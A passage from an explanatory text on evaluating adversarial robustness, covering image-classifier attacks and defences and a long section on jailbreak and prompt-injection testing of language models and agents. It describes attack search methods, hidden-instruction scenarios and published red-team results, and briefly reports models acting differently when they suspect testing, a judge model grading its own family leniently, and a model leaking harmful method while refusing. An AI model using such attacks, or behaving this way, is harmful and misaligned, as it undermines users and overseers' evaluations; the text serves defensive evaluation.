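| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16, and L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against L-infinity alone helped against the other attacks up to a point, but raising the training budget from 4 to 16 improved the L-infinity score while making the network worse against the other six. A developer who tested only under L-infinity would have chosen the wrong network. Lower clean accuracy accounts for only part of the decline, because between budgets of 4 and 32, clean accuracy fell by 16% of its value and mUAR by 25%.

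Training against both norms took twice as much computing as L2 training and raised the best mUAR by only 0.2. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the mUAR of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. This gain took little computing, but the resulting mUAR is still less than half of what L2 training achieved.

A successor, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, its score compares a model's accuracy with that of a model trained for the particular attack. The highest average score was 67.8 out of 100, but no model scored above 3.3 on its worst attack. Since the comparison model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, every defended model's accuracy must have fallen to 3.3% or less under at least one attack, below the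 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. Larger networks were not reliably more robust. When Dai and colleagues trained four sizes of ResNet, the two smaller ones generally did better across the range of attacks, although earlier work had found that larger networks are more robust under a single norm.

The worst-attack score uses the most damaging attack for the whole test set. Robust accuracy is stricter because it uses the most damaging attack for each image. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, its accuracy under each attack is 50%, but its robust accuracy against both is zero.

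## Adversarial tests of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its reply one token at a time. Adversarial search is harder on text than on images, and it is much less obvious which inputs to permit and what counts as a failure.

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change a token only by replacing it with a different one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and the attacker can't move between them in tiny steps.

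Norms don't help much either, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while translating it into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Text therefore has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget, within which the right answer almost always stays the same. Many tests let the attacker write anything instead of requiring a small change to an existing input.

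A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model may refuse a request and then answer half of it, so testers have to define what counts as a forbidden output and check every reply against that definition. Most models also generate text partly at random, so the same input can cause a failure once and not the next time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to make the model act against its user's interests, usually by hiding instructions in material the model will read.

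Suppose the marketplace with the handgun filter also runs an assistant that reads listings, answers buyers' questions and can issue refunds. The three robustness tests might look like this:

| Test | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Buyers' questions with random typing errors | Share answered correctly |
| Shift | Questions in a dialect, or about a trade, that the training data rarely covered | Share answered correctly |
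| Adversarial | A listing that someone keeps rewriting to make the assistant issue an improper refund | Whether it issues one, and after how many attempts |

Trying thousands of misspellings and keeping those that produce wrong answers is an adversarial test, even if each misspelling looks like an accident. A model that handles random typing errors well may still follow hidden instructions, because random errors almost never form an instruction.

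### How attackers search

In most attacks on language models, the attacker repeatedly proposes a batch of texts, scores the model's replies, and uses the most promising texts to write the next batch. The methods differ mainly in who or what writes the texts.

Gradient-guided search requires access to the model's weights. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers indicates which replacement tokens might help the attack. But a small change to the numbers usually gives a list that doesn't match any token, so the attacker has to choose a real token and run the model again to see whether it helped. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method, GCG, uses 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly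 with text.

A second language model can search instead. It writes candidate prompts and revises them based on the target's replies, so it doesn't need access to the target's weights. Some versions combine the best candidates from a pool, while others retrain the attacking model on its successful prompts.

Human testers, often called red-teamers, routinely beat the automated methods, whereas simple gradient attacks do far better than people against image classifiers. But skilled testers are expensive, and their results vary. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people through an online competition.

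Any of these searches can produce instructions that an attacker could hide in a document. This matters most for agents, which may be able to send email or edit files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. A realistic test gives the agent an ordinary task and places the hidden text where the agent will come across it.

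When a model reads images as well as text, an attacker can again make small pixel changes within a norm budget. CLIP-based attacks have used such changes to make commercial models misdescribe photographs, and tests that use only typed text do not cover this kind of attack.

### Fixed collections and attackers who adapt

The easiest test is to send the model a fixed collection of known attack texts. Anyone can repeat it, and it is useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new rounds of automated attacks.

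Like the images in ImageNet-A, the texts were chosen because they fooled earlier models, and they are not adjusted to the model under test. Developers can also train on them. A low attack success rate shows that the model resists those texts, and perhaps similar ones.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. They picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and did not limit computing power, so the result shows that the defences can be broken but not how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to break them. Defences for image classifiers had repeatedly failed in the same way.

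Anthropic's system card shows how much the attacker's strength can matter. The security firm Gray Swan trained an attacking model on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each. It later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, without Anthropic's extra filters for injected instructions:

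| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's threat model highly permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well. That is a fair objection to treating the rates as forecasts, but it doesn't make the ranking from the earlier attacker reliable.

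The Fable 5.1 figures also describe more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request as a cybersecurity risk, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, including all those that led to a successful attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but it might have done worse on the others, because the filter doesn't pick requests at random. The combined figure is the one that matters to users, since either model may answer their requests.

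Expert guidance also made a large difference in a test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them all against each of four models. It counted only universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area:

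| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

If 1,000 attacks built from random combinations of those techniques all fail, the true success rate of such attacks is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to attacks that use a new technique.

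### How scorers err

Some failures leave evidence that a program can check. If the hidden text contains an instruction to forward private messages, the test software can inspect what the agent sent. Checking only the agent's final reply could miss the failure, because the agent might forward the messages and then give the user a normal summary.

Forbidden advice is harder to score. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will count a reply as safe if it opens with a refusal and then gives a full answer, and as unsafe if it offers help but contains nothing useful. People score replies more accurately but can't read 100,000 of them, so large tests often use another language model to score them.

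When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 10 of 10,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. Those roughly 100 false successes raise the reported rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. A person can correct this by reading every flagged reply. Missed successes are much harder to find. If the judge overlooks two of the ten, a random check of 300 unflagged replies has only about a 6% chance of including either of them.

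An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse, because the search favours any text that gets a high score, including text that merely confuses the judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. The judge may also be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Testers should hide from the judge who wrote the text, and preferably use a judge from another developer.

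Careful human readers can still disagree about what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. On review, one turned out to be permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. The number of breaks is zero if judged by individual replies, four if judged by the final outcome, and eleven if judged by the testers themselves. The rule for counting breaks should be written down before the test starts.

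In another of Anthropic's tests, a user repeatedly asked for a list of political supporters with fabricated identities. Mythos 5.1 refused every time, but while refusing it described how to construct such a list, which a count of refusals would not show.

As with the handgun filter, a model could pass a test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, with how often it answers harmless ones. Anthropic similarly tests its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, running each ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. The figures for Opus 5 were 83.6% and 99.7%. Neither model is better on both measures, so the choice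 depends on which kind of error is worse for the user.

### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them fail. With a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts,

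1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A model that resists 99.9% of attempts would fail at least once in 63% of campaigns of 1,000 independent attempts, compared with 9.5% of campaigns of 100 and about 1% of campaigns of 10.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for one model at three numbers of attempts, which allows a check on the formula:

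| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, starting from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, and the figure can never exceed 50%. Variation between scenarios always makes the true success rate lower than the formula gives. Sending the same text repeatedly to a model that always gives the same reply has a similar effect, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too.

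Other departures help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on early ones. A text that succeeds once may also work again immediately, or for other people. However, an account ban can stop the attacker long before the kth attempt.

The formula shows that a low success rate per attempt isn't necessarily reassuring, but testers should also measure success over the number of attempts that matters, rather than extrapolate from the single-attempt rate, and report both. Anthropic's extra filters reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. Over 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. The filters would therefore help much less against an attacker who can try 200 times than against one who can try only once.

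The results can also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

### Results published in late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 card is unusually specific about attempts. Its other main results for Fable 5.1 were:

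| Test | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Operating a computer, adaptive attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 2 attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Using a browser, no extra safeguards | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 29 attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Using a browser, all safeguards on | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 0 |

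The zero in the last row is not conclusive, because the attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because targeted models usually do worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores probably understate what an attacker could do by working on Fable 5.1 directly.

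Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%. The September card gives it as 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic began testing with the fallback to older models. Gray Swan also mislabelled some earlier runs on other tests as "without thinking", although a change in default settings had left extended reasoning on. Testers should record such settings with every result.

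Human testers had little success against Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

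Figures from other developers are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. That looks slightly better than Fable 5.1's 1.0%, but Anthropic's figure allows 15 attempts. If Google's figure is for single attempts, it would rise to about 10% over 15 independent attempts. The two companies also used different attacks, so the figures don't support a ranking.

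Government testers have found weaknesses that may not show in these averages. The UK's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* (January 2026). That is about one for every 29 attempts, but every model was vulnerable. When the institute later tested GPT-5.5, it found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

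The institute also tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November 2026 release, as did Frontier Design and METR, an evaluation organisation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. Both new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured success rate of attacks on it will be too low, and more attempts under the same conditions won't correct the error.

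## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

A model has failed if an attack fools it within the stated limits. If the attack finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been badly chosen, badly tuned or broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

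When a model appears robust, the history of published defences is a good reason to suspect first that the attack was weak. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that hundreds of papers had proposed defences, but that they knew of only one, the PGD-based adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Independent checks are also rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers on defences, only one re-tests earlier defences.

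### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack while adversarial examples still exist. It can happen by accident, as when a network's scores are so large that the gradient rounds to zero. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They found three causes and, for each, an attack that still works.

Some defences break the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the network sees it. A pixel at 0.36 becomes 0.25, and a tiny change to it still gives 0.25, so the measured slope is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If g is the defence, f is the network and g(x) is close to x, the simplest approximation treats g as if it did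 nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

In the example, BPDA takes the network's slope at 0.25. If the slope is positive, the attack raises the original pixel from 0.36 to 0.38, which rounds to 0.5, so a change of 0.02 in the image changes the network's input by 0.25. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. The approximation also has to be limited to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass as well, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

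Other defences make the gradient random, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before each prediction. An attack step that helps at one size may do nothing at the next. An attacker can address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, by averaging the gradient over the defence's random draws.

The third cause is a long chain of computation, as in a defence that repeatedly runs a neural network to clean up the image. The gradient of the whole chain is roughly a product with one factor per stage. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the chain, or search only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterization.

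### Nine defences re-tested in 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The methods defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits set in each paper. The table gives the cases with the clearest before-and-after figures. The budget is L-infinity 0.031, about 8/255, except for image quilting, which uses an L2 budget.

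| Defence | Data | Gradient problem | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | Broken | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Broken | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | Broken and random | over 60% | 0% |
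| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed a wider attack as computationally impossible. EOT avoided an exhaustive search by drawing new patterns at every step. It succeeded on every image, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model was wrong all ten times they ran it.

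Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy in the re-test, which did not contradict the original claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%, probably because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the tester redesigns the attack for a particular model and its defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the better testing had worked, they chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques.

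These results are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, except that the diverse ensemble has a budget of 0.01:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After re-test | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the gradient over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Remove unstable final operations and change the loss |
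| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Use more steps, then a different kind of attack |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Average over 40 random draws |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Include the defence's image mixing in every gradient |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Aim at each wrong label in turn with a better loss |

Accuracy above zero after the re-test doesn't mean the defence helped. The network used with mixup inference scored 42.5% without it, so the defence added at most 1.4 points. ME-Net's 32% is below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves on the same type of network.

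Better attack settings did more than new ideas to break the diverse ensemble. Its developers had used three closely related attacks, each with ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, where it levelled off. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary, instead of outwards from the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero. A tester who stopped when extra steps no longer helped would have wrongly concluded that the model was 10% robust.

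The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training had a subtler flaw, which was in the attack's loss. This defense has a separate detector for each label and predicts the label whose detector gives the highest score. The attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels, but it could do so while raising the true label's score just as much. For example, if the true label scores 5 and the best wrong label scores 3, raising both by 4 gives 9 and 7. The attack's loss has improved from 3 to 7, but the prediction is the same. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can maximize it perfectly and still miss inputs that would fool the model.

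Attacks on defences that reject suspicious inputs need another objective. One detector in the study measured how much an image's scores shifted when it added random noise. It had caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, because standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

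### AutoAttack

The usual remedy for careless testing is better advice, but Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They proposed a standard set of attacks with no settings to choose. AutoAttack combines four:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels
- FAB, aimed at nine wrong labels
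- Square Attack, run once with 5,000 queries

The attacks in AutoAttack compensate for one another's weaknesses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish when a model is very confident, while the DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. FAB looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss, so it may succeed where maximizing the loss fails. Square Attack uses no gradients. An image that survives every attack requires about 9,700 passes through the network, more than half of them for Square Attack.

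Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Diffusion purification and other recent re-tests

Diffusion purification, a newer defence, adds random noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise in many small steps, in the hope that any adversarial change disappears too. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against such defences: the gradients vanish or explode, the computation needs too much memory, and the outputs are very random.

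The original test of the purifier DiffPure avoided the memory problem by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this approximation because its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Later testers computed the exact gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest, which takes longer but uses less memory. Using exact gradients and EOT, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that DiffPure and another purifier, GDMP, did worse than their developers had claimed.

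*ADBM* (2024) considered even the earlier re-tests of DiffPure insufficient. At 8/255, it measured robust accuracy of 42.2% when the purifier used 100 noise steps and 49.0% with 150. Habibi and colleagues cite 71.3% for DiffPure under a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. A gap of more than 20 points is hard to explain by possible differences in classifiers and test images alone.

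*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses when the attacker computes gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (2026), from a second team, confirmed the result using one of their attacks, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes guided by a measure of visual similarity. It reduced the accuracy of two purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This attack does not keep to a standard norm budget, so the 0.0% results don't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255.

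*TARO* also proposes a purifier, which stayed substantially more robust under the same attack and under images made to attack another purifier. An attack that an independent team designs for the new purifier would be more demanding than either test. Many of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study had also survived attacks borrowed from earlier work.

Ordinary adversarial training can mask gradients too. Talluri describes 2025 work by Li and others on TRADES, a widely used method whose loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness. Certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight between the two terms led to masking, which made models seem more robust than they were. Testers therefore need to check each new model for masking, even when it was trained with a well-regarded method.

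### Checks on the attack

Before running any checks, the tester should remove the defence and confirm that the attack defeats the bare network. If the defence is random, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the randomness at one value first. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. The following checks then go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls, the attack had not finished. If it rises, there is probably an error in the code, since an attack that keeps its best result can't get worse with more steps. At 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues mention a case that took a million.

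2. Keep raising the budget. Accuracy should never rise, and with no limit it should reach zero, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another category. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, a ten-category classifier can't beat random guessing at 10%. The model with error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40% there. Its developers saw a falling curve and took it as evidence of real robustness, but the curve should have fallen much further.

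3. Compare PGD with a single step of FGSM. If the single step finds more errors, PGD is probably getting stuck, and a plot of the loss at each step may reveal where.

4. Compare white-box with black-box attacks, image by image. The black-box attack should find almost nothing that the white-box attack missed. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding scored 80% against its developers' white-box attack but 67% against images prepared on another model. That alone showed that the 80% was wrong.

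5. Try random changes within the budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 per image, or a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. If random search finds an error that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs work.

Random search reduced the accuracy of one of the thirteen defences, a classifier for handwritten digits, to below 50% with a few thousand attempts per image. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the model's randomness, which made it mislabel even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. For a randomised model, the report should therefore state how many tries the attacker is allowed and how often the model must be wrong for the attack to count as a success.

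Two further comparisons take little extra work. An adaptive attack should do clearly better than one that ignores the defence. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the mixup inference evaluation because the two had given similar results. Attacks that use different but reasonable loss functions, however, should give similar results. In another of the thirteen papers, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with another, because the developers' version of PGD had left out the sign function.

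A failed check reveals a problem with the attack, but passing every check doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item on their list. Asymmetrical adversarial training is close to an example. Its developers had tested the parts separately and designed an attack for the whole, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to resist their attacks too. The mistake was in the loss function of the developers' attack, so more steps and restarts would not have revealed it.

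### What the noise test can reveal about a defence

The earlier noise results provide a check that doesn't depend on any attack. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for several published ImageNet defences already known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding. None improved on the undefended model, so a noise test would have raised doubts about all of them before anyone designed a special attack.

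Suppose an ordinary model fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The half-space formula then puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. If a defence doubled that distance, the failure rate in the same noise would fall to about two in a million, a drop that would be obvious in a noise test. If the failure rate stays at 1%, the nearest error probably hasn't moved, even if the attack results suggest it has. The comparison works only at a noise level where the undefended model makes a measurable number of errors.

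On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model did better in noise than an ordinary network, as the formula predicts. On MNIST, their model did worse, scoring 78.2% at σ = 0.3 compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, even though it resisted small L-infinity changes. A tester who relied on noise alone would have wrongly dismissed it. The formula assumes a nearly flat boundary and an L2 budget, and neither assumption held for this model.

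Higher accuracy under noise does not establish adversarial robustness, as Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 showed. Noise testing is probably worthless as a check on diffusion purifiers, because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise. It is most useful as a warning when a defence has a large reported gain under attack but none under noise, a discrepancy that needs an explanation.

### Can a fixed set of attacks replace an adaptive one?

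Two papers published within a month of each other in 2020 reached different conclusions about automating attacks. Croce and Hein wanted a test that works without tuning for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they attacked.

A fixed set of attacks is most useful for comparing many models, because everyone runs the same attacks, nobody can choose convenient settings, and a weak result can't be blamed on the tester's lack of skill. It also suits ordinary networks whose outputs are not random and whose gradients are easy to compute, since AutoAttack's component attacks were designed for them.

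AutoAttack can still miss errors. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and others beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. Their attack handles losses with two terms, where the gradient of one can be so much larger than the other's that it pushes the search in a poor direction. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well against a known set of attacks, perhaps without realising that they have only made those attacks fail.

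Standard attacks have not settled whether Habibi and colleagues' 2026 network is robust. Its internal units start from random states and influence one another like coupled oscillators, and it uses neither adversarial training nor purification. It scored 76.6% at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for random models. But the same protocol gave the 71.3% they cite for DiffPure, well above the 42% to 49% in *ADBM*, so a high score under it may overstate robustness. Their further checks, including PGD, Square Attack and images prepared on another network, were also standard attacks. The network may be unusually robust, but an attack designed around its oscillators would test that much better than more runs of the standard set.

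Automation may eventually handle part of the adaptive work. Talluri's AUTO-ART screens models for masked gradients before the compute-intensive attacks begin, and 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masking. That figure doesn't show how many masked models it missed. Talluri also describes a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents tried to break defences on their own. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real defences, while a stronger model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results are now a poor guide to what the latest agents can do, but they show that agents can do much better on exercises than on researchers' actual code.

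For now, a sensible rule is to run AutoAttack on every model and to add an adaptive attack whenever the model has a feature AutoAttack was not built for, such as random outputs, a step that cleans the image, a detector that rejects inputs or an unusual training loss. A security claim needs an adaptive attack even if the model has none of these features, because a real attacker would study the defence.

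The tester also needs a reason to stop. Tramèr and colleagues explained why they stopped attacking asymmetrical adversarial training, which still had 37% accuracy after their best attack. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients. The attack was also simple, which made mistakes less likely. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They thought a much lower figure was unlikely, but acknowledged that without a proof the estimate would always depend on the attacks they had tried.

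## Proving that no attack within the budget can succeed

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Suppose a network misclassifies 600 of 1,000 test images, either unmodified or under attack, and a verifier proves that no permitted change can make it misclassify another 350. Its robust accuracy is then between 35% and 40%. For the other 50 images, the attacks found no error and the verifier found no proof. Better attacks or proofs can only narrow the range between the two bounds.

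### What a verifier checks

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image x with correct label y, and a budget ε. For a classifier, it tries to prove that

the minimum, over every x′ within ε of x, of (score of y − highest wrong score) is above zero

Every image PGD tries gives a value at or above this minimum, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound. A verifier calculates a lower bound, which is a number that the minimum can't be less than. If the lower bound is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed.

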